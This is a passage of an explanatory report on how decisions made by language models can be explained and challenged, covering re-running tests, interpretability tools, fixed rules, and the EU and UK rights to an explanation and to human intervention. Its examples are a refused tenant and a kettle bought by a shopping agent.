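so the true difference is probably between 22 and 40 points. The order clearly matters, whatever the agent gave as its reason.

This shows the agent's tendency, but not why it bought kettle A for the man. Moving kettle A from last place to first doubles how often the agent buys it, so at least half of the purchases made when it is listed first depended on its position. Nobody can tell whether the man's purchase was one of them. Even with kettle A in last place, the agent would have bought it almost a third of the time.

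The test also has to use the same model version and page as the original decision. The ACES researchers found that a provider can change a model without changing its name. A shop's prices and rankings can also change within hours, so if nobody saved the page, the provider can only test how the agent behaves in the shop as it is now.

Changing only one thing is harder than it sounds. If the letting firm adds the missing rent payment to the tenant's statements, her letter explains a gap that no longer exists, and the double payment the next month looks odd. Mayne and colleagues avoided incoherent cases by taking both profiles in each pair from real data, but a firm is unlikely to have a second applicant with almost the same file. Changing a surname is easier, provided the firm changes it in every document. The firm should also make a few trivial changes for comparison, such as moving a comma.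 If those shift the refusal rate by ten points, a ten-point shift from changing the surname is weak evidence that the surname matters.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose either the missing month or the tenant's spelling would be enough for the model to refuse her. Correcting only one leaves the refusal in place, so each factor looks irrelevant. Testing changes in pairs solves this but takes many more runs. A firm that tests 20 details at the 95% confidence level should also expect about one false alarm, even if none of them matters.

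Outsiders can run some of these tests. The sole trader could give the same agent the same request a few hundred times, if she can afford it, and see how often it picks her kettle. She can also rewrite her product description and repeat the test. She can't reorder the search results, and she doesn't know what information the man's agent had about him.

### Looking inside the model

Re-running shows how the output varies with the input, but not how the model gets from one to the other. Researchers who have the model's weights can study that process directly. One tool is an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal components that were active for one prompt and how strongly each influenced the others and the next token. Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to find the two shortcuts in their addition example. In patching, researchers copy part of the model's internal state from one run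 into another and see whether the output changes. The firm's provider could run the model on a version of the tenant's file with every month's rent paid, copy part of the internal state into a run on her real file, and see whether the chance of refusal falls.

Some methods turn a model's internal state into words. Patchscopes does this by inserting the state into a new prompt and letting the model continue the text. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026) describes how researchers used it on two-step questions, such as where the author of a certain novel was born. A model can identify the author first, or it can take a shortcut from the title to the place because the two often appear together. Patchscopes found the author in the model's internal state when the model took both steps, but not when the question allowed the shortcut. Once researchers removed the shortcuts, performance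 fell by nearly a factor of three.

A similar check might show whether the firm's model had inferred that the tenant paid her rent late or had only responded to words like "missed" and "rent". But a description from Patchscopes is also generated text, so it could be plausible but wrong. Patching can test the description, because if it is right, changing the internal state it describes should change the verdict in the expected way.

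These methods get closer to the actual decision than re-running does. If the firm stored the tenant's file and the model's reasoning, the provider can run both through the same model and repeat nearly the same calculations. It could then find out why "refuse" had, say, a 60% chance. It couldn't find out from the model why the random draw landed on "refuse", because the software makes that draw after the model has finished its calculations.

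The work is labor-intensive. Each attribution graph covers one output token, and half a page of reasoning contains hundreds. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the results took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Pan and colleagues say that the field still lacks a unified theory of how models reason in several steps.

An outside party usually can't do any of this, and that includes the firm if it rents a commercial model over the internet, since only the provider has the weights. With an open-weight model, the tenant could in principle hire an expert, but she would still need everything the firm gave the model, including the full instruction. She would also have to trust the expert's result, since hardly anyone else could interpret it.

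### Letting fixed rules decide

The firm could also use its model only to read the file and fill in a form, then decide by applying fixed, published rules to it. One rule might require an income of at least two and a half times the rent. Another might exclude anyone with a month's rent unpaid in the past year, unless the statements show that they paid it later.

Suppose the flat costs £900 a month. The model records an income of £2,400, one missed rent payment and a double payment the month after, and it gives the page number for each entry. The tenant's income is 2.7 times the rent and she made up the missed payment, so she meets the rules. If she hadn't, the firm could have told her which rule and which facts led to the refusal.

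The idea is older than generative models. Wachter and colleagues quote an early example in which a rule-based system justifies a tax cut by listing the conditions for one and noting that they are met. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) takes a related approach to probabilities, building a new estimate from the contributions of named factors rather than explaining one that a language model has already made.

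The rules produce the decision, so an explanation that cites them is faithful to that step, and anyone can repeat the step by hand. But the model can still make errors when it fills in the form. If it overlooks the double payment and enters "not paid later", the rules will still produce a refusal. A model that gets each of ten entries right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will make at least one mistake in about 18% of files. The firm also can't be sure why the model made a particular mistake. Bad spelling in her letter might have made it less likely to accept her explanation.

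The reply is correct, but an error in the form is much easier to deal with. If the entry is "You never paid the rent for May", the tenant can disprove it with one page of her bank statement. A member of staff can do the same without knowing anything about language models. The tenant doesn't need to know why the model overlooked the payment to get the entry corrected, although a regulator looking for discrimination would need to know.

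This advantage depends on what the form records. If an entry is "reliability: high, medium or low", the model is still making the decision, and the rules only convert its rating into an outcome. Ul Haq and colleagues' CV test worked much like this, and the shortlists still changed from run to run. Amounts and dates are safer entries than judgements of character, but a firm that uses only amounts and dates loses much of the benefit of a model that can read a letter. Its rules will also be wrong for some people in ways nobody foresaw.

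Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest another way to take the decision away from the model. The model would produce only arguments for and against, and a person would decide. This keeps more of the letter's detail, but the arguments can still influence the person's choice.

Fixed rules could help with the kettle too. The man could tell his agent to buy the best-rated kettle under £60 that holds at least 1.5 litres and has at least 500 reviews. If the sole trader's kettle has 40 reviews, the rule explains why the agent passed it over, and she can act on that if somebody tells her the rule. The order of the list would then matter only for ties. However, the agent would still write its own search query, and it can't apply the rule to a kettle that the search didn't find.

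Most of these methods work only if somebody kept the right records when the system made the decision.

| Method | What it reveals | Who can run it | What somebody must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP or LIME | An estimate of how much each input contributed to a score | The firm, or anyone who can query the model and has suitable comparison data | The inputs, model version, comparison data and settings |
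| Counterfactual search | A change that would have altered the outcome | Anyone who can query the model repeatedly | The inputs, model version, required score and measure of distance |
| Re-running with one change | How far one detail shifts the chance of an outcome | The firm or provider; outsiders in part | The full instruction, documents or web pages, model version and settings |
| Attribution graphs and patching | Which internal states influenced the probabilities | The provider, or experts if the model is open-weight | The weights, the full input and all the text the model generated |
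| Fixed rules | The rule that decided the case and the facts it used | Anyone with the rules and the completed form | The rules in force, the form and the source of each entry |

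## The legal duty to explain an automated decision

The law determines how much the letting firm has to tell the tenant. In the European Union, the leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began with a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), had rated her credit too poor. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. People can ask for this information at least when a decision about them rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly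 significant effects.

D&B challenged the order in court. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and it argued that it was entitled to withhold anything more to protect its trade secrets. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the GDPR, because CK couldn't tell from this information how D&B had arrived at its prediction about her. D&B still told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, rejected her application, saying D&B had done enough, so she took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

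That court appointed an expert, who concluded that D&B had to give CK the data about her that it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert said D&B should also give her a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

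The Viennese court had good reason to want such a check. The information D&B had sent CK showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the operator received an assessment that rated her a bad risk for a contract of €10 a month. If that is right, D&B had explained a different calculation from the one that lost her the contract. The court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires in such a case.

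### What the Court of Justice held

The Court first interpreted "meaningful", which is translated differently across the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean useful, the Romanian one means relevant, and the Spanish and Polish ones stress importance. The English and German words can mean both that the information is understandable and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a firm can't choose the easiest one. It then interpreted "logic" by drawing on the Czech and Polish versions, which use words for "procedure" and "principles".

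Its answer combines the two. A person can require the controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used her data to reach a particular result. The explanation must be concise, easily accessible and in plain language.

D&B couldn't meet this standard by sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because the Court held that neither is concise and intelligible enough. It cited guidelines by European data protection regulators, under which a controller should find simple ways to tell people the rationale or criteria behind a decision but need not disclose the full algorithm. It added that a complex system does not relieve the controller of the duty to explain.

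The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises the ruling as a duty to provide detailed information on "the data and formulas". This is closer to what the Viennese expert wanted than to what the Court decided. A controller that followed the summary could send its customers several pages of formulas and still break the law.

The Court suggested that, for profiling like D&B's, it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, or something close to it. The Court left the Viennese court to decide whether such an explanation would be sufficiently transparent and intelligible.

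The ruling comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation with the word "actually". If D&B's real assessment of CK differed from the one it described to her, D&B has to explain how it reached the real one. The expert had proposed a way for CK to check the explanation, but the Court did not give it to her. She can check her own data under another part of Article 15, and she can demand the credit profile that D&B made for the operator. She will probably have to rely on an authority or a court to determine whether D&B's description of its procedure is true.

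The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also differs slightly from the judgment. According to the release, people must be able to understand which of their data a controller used and how. The corresponding paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data the controller used. The release isn't binding, but it is hard to see how anyone could explain a procedure without describing what it did with the data.

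The Viennese court, not the Court of Justice, decides the dispute between CK and the city. It must follow the Court of Justice's reading of the GDPR, as must other national courts that face a similar question.

### The earlier dispute over the right

Before this ruling, it was unclear whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the umbrella group for Europe's national consumer organisations, describes the question as widely debated.

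The text of the law supports either view. Article 22(3), the provision on challenging automated decisions, lists the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, but does not mention an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, but recitals only help lawyers interpret a law and do not create rights by themselves. A sceptic could infer that the legislators left the right out on purpose and that Article 15 requires only a general description of the system.

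The Court read the recital and Article 15 together and found "a genuine right to an explanation". That right covers both the mechanism behind the decision and the result for the person concerned. Explaining the result matters because a true account of the general rules can mislead a person about her own case, as with Kim and Routledge's scoring rule.

The Court justified the right by the information's main purpose, which is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. Someone who doesn't understand the reasons can't make full use of those rights. In a 2019 passage that BEUC quotes, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski similarly argues that a person with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and a person with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors counted.

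The Court said that without an explanation, the right to contest an automated decision would not protect people "in full". This wording leaves open the possibility that a challenge without an explanation could still protect them in part.

### Trade secrets

D&B's case illustrates the industry's side of the argument. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it has commercial value because it is secret. A credit agency sells the results of its calculations, and a competitor who had the formula could sell them too. Austrian law protected such businesses. As a rule, it denied people access to their data where access would compromise a trade secret of the controller or someone else.

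The Court held that the GDPR rules out a general exclusion of this kind. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and may release all or only some of the information to the person. D&B can therefore withhold its formula from CK if the balance favours secrecy, but it can't decide that alone.

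This arrangement also allows somebody to compare the explanation with the actual calculation. An official could repeat a scorecard's sum, but would have to run the tenant's file through the letting firm's language model many times. A firm that rents its model over the internet can't hand it over, because the model is the provider's secret. The judgment concerns a credit agency that ran its own assessments, and it does not settle what happens when the controller doesn't have the information either.

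### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The right doesn't extend to the annex's entry on critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements".

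According to an annotated copy of Article 86, a deployer is any person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The letting firm is therefore a deployer, and the tenant has to ask the firm for an explanation, not the company that built its model.

Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right in that it is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. It can cover a decision in which a member of staff read the model's recommendation and then made up her own mind. BEUC describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, but that word does not appear in the article. Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already gives a person an explanation, so it will probably matter most for decisions in which a human played a real part.

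It covers a narrower range of systems. Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, points out. A model that reads bank statements to judge whether a tenant will pay rent does something very similar, but assessing a tenant isn't obviously the same as assessing a borrower. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026, and the final ones are not due until August 2027.

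### Whether Article 86 already applies

Under the original AI Act, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), still gives that date. But in July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems.

The final text of the Omnibus, issued by the Council of the European Union (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections set out which systems count as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of the businesses that provide and use them. For Annex III systems, they now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus neither amends nor postpones it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally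 applicable. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns that anyone who assumes a blanket extension may overlook duties that still apply.

Article 86 seems to have formally applied since August 2026, but it may cover very few systems. The right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A tenant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

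The Omnibus also contains a transitional rule that is harder for her to overcome. Apart from its outright prohibitions, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly on or after that date. Any system the letting firm uses today is covered by this rule. Read literally, the rule means that the firm does not yet owe her an explanation under Article 86, and may not owe her one after December 2027 either if it makes no significant change to the design. The exemption is narrower for public authorities, since systems intended for their use must comply by August 2030 in any case.

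This conclusion is an inference from the wording, and a court might prefer a reading that gives the right some effect sooner. Lawyers' summaries do little to settle the question. Cooley, an American law firm, lists several duties that kept their August 2026 date, including the duty to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, but not Article 86.

Even a firm that wanted to comply now could lack the information to explain a decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, a deployer is supposed to get that information from the provider's instructions for use. The provider's duty to supply those instructions is in Chapter III, so it also does not apply until December 2027.

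### What BEUC wants from an explanation

BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines on Article 86, and would consider new legislation if they don't work. It thinks an explanation should cover the system's purpose, the data it used and how it reached the outcome. It also thinks firms should provide one without waiting for a request, at least when a decision has significant effects. A firm that thinks it owes no explanation should have to say why within a short, fixed time.

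BEUC also sees the explanation as the first step of a complaint. A consumer would ask the firm for one under Article 86 and, if it suggested a breach of the Act, complain to the national market surveillance authority under Article 85. But when the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that several member states had not yet appointed authorities for some kinds of system.

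BEUC's legal argument relies heavily on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. BEUC argues that the Court's approach should carry over to the AI Act because the GDPR and the AI Act both use the word "meaningful" and both have to be read in light of their purpose. That is reasonable, but the Court interpreted only the GDPR, and the two provisions require different things. The AI Act's "main elements of the decision" could mean something less than the GDPR standard of the procedure and principles a firm actually applied, and a firm that wanted to disclose little would argue for that narrower reading.

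BEUC's proposal is more doubtful where it expects an explanation to let consumers recognise that a system used biased data or that nobody properly oversaw it. An explanation of one refusal will rarely show either. Finding bias takes tests across many applications, which a regulator can order but a single applicant can't. BEUC's demand for a reasoned refusal seems more useful to the applicant, because it would at least give her a document to take to somebody who can order such tests.

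### What the firm would have to tell the tenant

Suppose the flat is in Dublin, so EU law applies. Nobody at the firm read the tenant's file, and losing a home she could afford is very plausibly a significant effect, so Article 15(1)(h) should cover the refusal. The Court has not ruled on a decision made by a language model, and what follows applies its reasoning to one.

The firm might send her the model's chain of thought. Half a page of readable prose avoids the Court's objection to a formula, though several pages could fail as a description of every step. A greater difficulty is that the firm has to explain what it actually applied. A chain of thought often leaves out what drove the model's answer, so the firm can't honestly vouch for the text without testing it. If it sends the text untested, it risks giving her a readable account of something other than the decision, as D&B apparently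 did with a customer.

The tenant may also be entitled to the chain of thought as data about her, whether or not it counts as an explanation. The Court held that CK could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile that D&B had produced about her, and a stored paragraph that calls the tenant an arrears risk looks much like such a profile.

The judgment gives the most support to a counterfactual, but the Court seems to have had in mind a system that gives the same result for the same data. The firm's model can give different verdicts on the same file, so the firm would have to tell the tenant how often the model refuses her file and how often it refuses the same file with no month missing. From these two numbers, which anyone can follow, she would learn how much the missing month mattered and that chance played a part. A court might well accept this, provided that the firm had actually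 run the tests. Asking the model what would have changed its verdict is much easier, but it would leave the firm with the same problem as the chain of thought. The firm would also need to list the documents it used, because the tenant must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision.

A list of factors fits Article 86 best, if that article applies to her at all. The firm could state that a language model decided alone and that the main elements were her income and the month with no rent. As Debevoise describes it, American credit law similarly requires a lender that refuses a mortgage to identify the main factors behind the refusal. Under the GDPR, a bare list looks insufficient. D&B had told CK that it gave certain data equal weight, and the Austrian court found that she still couldn't understand her score. A list would be stronger if the firm explained how each factor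 affected the decision, and stronger still if it had measured those effects by re-running the file.

All three answers leave out the principles. The firm instructed the model only to accept or refuse, so it never adopted any principles, and it doesn't know what regularities the model follows. The model's complexity doesn't excuse the firm. A firm that uses a system nobody can explain for significant decisions takes on a duty it may be unable to perform, although the judgment doesn't prohibit such systems. If the model only filled in a form and published rules determined the decision, the firm could meet the duty in a few sentences.

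The sole trader who lost the kettle sale can expect much less from either law. The man who bought the other kettle was shopping for himself, so he isn't a deployer under the AI Act and owes her no explanation. The GDPR would help her only if the agent had used her personal data to make a decision with a significant effect on her, and losing one £38 sale is very unlikely to count as significant.

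## The right to human intervention, and who can use it

The tenant can ask the letting firm to involve a person in the decision, as well as to explain it. The right to human intervention, as both laws call it, comes from Article 22 of the GDPR in the European Union and from the four articles that replaced it in Britain in February 2026. How much it helps her depends on when that person gets involved and what they can change.

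### Where a person can come in

A member of staff might read the tenant's file and the model's recommendation before the firm decides. The ICO calls this human involvement. If the involvement is meaningful, the decision isn't automated, and the right to human intervention doesn't apply.

The firm might also have someone watch the system as a whole. If the share of applicants the system refused jumped from 40% to 70% overnight, that person could switch it off without having heard of the tenant. This is called human oversight, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed this and other duties. The Act doesn't entitle the tenant to have the overseer look at her case.

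Once the firm has sent the refusal, a member of staff could check it for error or decide the case afresh, and only a fresh decision is human re-decision. If she only checks whether the model misread anything, she might leave the refusal in place, because the statements do show a month with no rent payment. If she instead decides afresh whether to let the flat to this applicant, the letter about the landlord's change of bank may well persuade her to.

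A customer can sometimes undo the result himself. The man whose agent chose the kettle, for example, can return it without persuading anyone that the choice was bad.

Consumer law can give a customer a right to cancel. Data protection law gives a tenant a right to have an automated decision reviewed by someone who can change the outcome. That review is more than an error check, but it is not clearly a fresh decision. Neither British nor EU law gives people a general right to have a person involved from the start, although the EU's restrictions on automated decisions come close.

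### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban on solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The ban covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must give the person the rights in Article 22(3), including the right to human intervention. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

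If the flat is in Dublin, the firm must justify using the model at all. It would probably argue that it needed automation to enter into a tenancy. The tenant can reply that the firm's staff could have read the files, so automation was merely cheaper. If she is right and never gave explicit consent, the firm broke the law by using the model to decide, even if it offers her a review afterwards.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when there is a person at the end of the process. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-634/21 on SCHUFA, the German credit agency. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave her bank a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It noted that banks refused loans in almost all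 cases where the score was poor. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the agency would not have had to explain its scoring to her, and the bank would generally not have had the information to do so.

Suppose the letting firm had bought a score from a tenant-referencing company and nearly always followed such scores. The tenant could then ask the referencing company for human intervention, even if someone at the letting firm had signed the refusal. But the referencing company's reviewer could change only the score, so the tenant would still have to persuade the letting firm to offer her the flat.

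### A proposal to relax the ban

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the plan, the change would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a controller treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could make the same decision, which would defeat the Dublin tenant's best argument.

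The EU has not adopted the proposal, so the existing Article 22 applies for now. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). But Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the European Parliament had no position yet and had more than 1,000 amendments to consider. Negotiations between the two can't start until the Parliament has a position. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from an early Council compromise draft.

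### The British articles

Britain has already made a similar change. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Under the new provisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, a letting firm in Leeds doesn't have to show that it needed to automate a decision. The provisions came into force on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

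Article 22B, in the chapter on *Rights of the data subject*, keeps a stricter rule for special category data, such as information about health. A firm can't base a significant automated decision even partly on such data unless it has explicit consent or meets other narrow conditions. A firm that uses a language model can leave health off its application form, but it can't stop applicants from mentioning an illness in a covering letter, and the model processes the whole letter. The firm may then be unable to tell whether the illness played any part in a refusal.

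Article 22C requires four safeguards for every significant automated decision. The firm must give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations specifying that particular cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement, and that particular effects do or do not count as "similarly significant". Parliament would have to approve the regulations, but a government could use them to narrow the right considerably without amending Article 22C, for example by classing a certain kind of sign-off as meaningful human involvement.

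The ICO published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. The closing date for the consultation was 29 May, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, and the guidance was still a draft in June. The ICO says the final version will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives an example close to the tenant's case, in which a lettings platform analyses a person's letting history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour, and automatically allows or prevents the lease. The ICO classes this as a decision because the system evaluates personal information. It also lists access to housing as something that can make a decision significant, so the tenant should have little trouble showing that Article 22C covers her refusal.

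The ICO contrasts this with a business that decides in advance which payment cards it takes. Software that rejects the other cards is only applying a human's rule, so it makes no decision itself. A letting firm that had replaced its model's verdict with fixed, published rules would have a weaker argument that its managers decided every case when they wrote the rules. A card rule involves no assessment of the customer, whereas somebody or something still has to read the tenant's statements and work out whether she later made the missed payment. If the firm's argument succeeded, the tenant would lose her right to a human reviewer just when the firm became able to explain its refusals.

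### When human involvement is meaningful

The draft guidance has five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should review the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data behind the decision.

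A person must be meaningfully involved in each decision. If a firm's staff check one refusal in ten, the other nine are still automated. The involvement must also come before the firm applies the decision, and designing the system or entering the data doesn't count. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank sets credit limits by algorithm and has a person look at a case only when a customer complains. Those decisions lack meaningful human involvement, so reviewing complaints doesn't exempt the bank from the rules on automated decisions.

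Article 22A also requires anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for reviewers to fully explain or challenge the result. On this view, an opaque system weakens human review as well as explanation.

In the ICO's example of sufficient human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. If she instead signs every warning the system suggests without really considering the case, the organisation fails the ICO's criteria, even though its procedure is the same on paper.

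In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a challenge by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had made the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. An organisation that relies on a human reviewer may therefore have to prove that the reviewer was capable of disagreeing with the system.

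The drivers' difficulty was that Uber held nearly all the evidence about how it made its decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes related cases in which drivers used their right of access under the GDPR, and the same court ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. The article also reports a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec argue that the Digital Omnibus could make such cases harder to win, because a company could object that a worker wanted the data for an employment dispute. So even if Article 22 survives unchanged, people may find it harder to prove that it covers them.

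The tenant has an easier case, since nobody at her firm opened the file. But if the firm claimed that somebody had, she would have no way to check. The ICO tells organisations to record how the human took part, so she could at least ask for that record. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### What the reviewer has to do

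Human intervention comes after an automated decision, when the person affected asks for it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) describes it as a review by someone who has the authority to change the decision. The reviewer should have all the data and original facts that the system used, and must consider any new evidence the affected person supplies.

At the letting firm, that means somebody reads the bank statements, the letter about the landlord's bank, and the confirmation the tenant has since got from her old landlord. This goes beyond checking whether the model misread the file, because the model never had the confirmation. But the ICO describes reviewing a decision rather than making it again, so a reviewer who asked only whether the refusal was reasonable could claim to have done the job, especially if she started from the model's output.

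Both this reviewer and someone involved before the decision need to understand the system's outputs, limitations and risks, but only the person involved beforehand needs to understand its logic. The ICO gives no reason for the difference, which may be an accident of drafting. The lighter requirement for reviewers makes compliance easier for firms that use language models, since they would struggle to find anyone who understood the logic of a particular decision.

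The ICO still expects the firm to explain the decision. It interprets "information about decisions" in Article 22C as an account of the individual outcome, including which factors contributed to it. It also wants firms to use systems that produce an audit trail of the key decision points. If a system evaluated alternatives, the firm should understand why it didn't select them. A British firm that relied on its model's chain of thought to explain a decision would have much the same difficulty as an EU firm after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

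The firm has a month to act on the tenant's request, and can take two more if the request is complex. By then it will probably have let the flat to someone else. Article 22C doesn't oblige it to keep the flat empty in the meantime. The ICO suggests that firms consider how far people can reverse a decision's effects within a certain time, but only when planning how to receive their representations. A tenant would benefit much more from a review within two days than from a thorough one after four weeks.

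Reviews can also help applicants who never ask for one. The ICO wants firms to monitor the results, because if reviewers regularly change decisions, the system may be faulty. The right to intervention belongs to the person affected, who decides when to use it, so a firm's random checks can't replace it.

### Whether a kettle purchase is significant

The man with the kettle could in theory ask for human intervention, since software chose how to spend his money. But the decision has to be significant, and buying a £45 kettle almost certainly isn't. The ICO contrasts significant decisions, such as refusing a credit application, with a video service's automatic recommendations, which influence what people watch but don't usually affect their lives in the same way.

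The guidance also stresses context, and the purchase could matter a good deal if the man had £70 to last until payday. The ICO adds that an organisation that can't confidently tell whom a decision will seriously affect should apply the safeguards to everyone. A company whose agent shops for millions of people can't easily tell who is short of money, so on a strict reading it would have to offer a human reviewer for every kettle the agent buys. That seems excessive for something the buyer can return. Requiring a reviewer would be more reasonable if the agent chose his home insurance or applied for a loan.

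For a purchase like that, he would still have to work out whom to ask. Article 22C applies to decisions taken by or on behalf of a controller, and the man isn't one because the UK GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity. The Society for Computers & Law's *When AI Acts* points out that several organisations may supply an agent's model, tools and data, which makes it considerably harder to determine who the controller is.

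The sole trader's position is worse. The GDPR gives her no right to an explanation or to human intervention over one lost sale. The buyer's agent compared two kettles and made no decision about her, except in the sense that any purchase is a decision about the sellers who weren't chosen. She has no claim against the buyer and probably none against the agent's provider.

She might have one if the provider kept a trust score for sellers and stopped buying from her because hers was low. The ICO lists reputation among the things a significant decision can affect, and gives automated trust ratings as an example. The score would concern her personally, and she could lose much of her income if a widely used agent stopped buying from her. If a separate company produced the score and agents relied heavily on it, the SCHUFA ruling would support a claim against that company in the EU. British courts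 don't have to follow the ruling, but they may take it into account.

If she had set up a limited company, the company would have no such claim, because the GDPR protects only living people. Two kettle sellers with the same turnover and the same bad score could have different rights because one had registered a company. This distinction makes sense in data protection law, which exists to protect individuals, but it is a poor way to decide which sellers need a human to look at their case.

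### Approval and cancellation by the customer

The man's most useful safeguards come from outside data protection law. The simplest is to approve each purchase before the agent pays. Article 22A doesn't specify who must provide the meaningful human involvement, so his own approval might mean the purchase isn't solely automated. But by the ICO's criteria, tapping a screen that shows only the chosen kettle would be little meaningful involvement. Setting a £60 spending limit in advance would hardly count, because he would have no particular purchase to consider at that point.

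Most people seem to want an approval step. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an AI agent. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, it also wants them to establish what the customer has agreed to and how far the agent's authority goes, and to plan how to help when a transaction goes wrong.

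The man can usually cancel if he changes his mind after paying. In Britain and the EU, a consumer who buys goods online from a business generally has 14 days after delivery to withdraw from the contract. He doesn't have to give a reason or show that his agent made a mistake. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but can deduct something if the man used the kettle more than testing it required. The man may have to pay the return postage.

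The right to cancel is stronger than the tenant's right because the buyer doesn't need anyone's agreement. It doesn't cover some purchases, including made-to-measure goods, food that spoils quickly, and hotel rooms or concert tickets for a fixed date, which people may well ask an agent to book. The buyer also learns nothing about brand B by cancelling. If he returns the first kettle and gives the agent the same instruction, it may buy the same kettle again.

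When a buyer returns a kettle that an AI agent chose for him, the retailer bears much of the cost. He exercises the right against the retailer, which may have described the kettle accurately, and not against the company whose agent misjudged what he wanted. If agents often buy unsuitable products, retailers will have to handle the returns.

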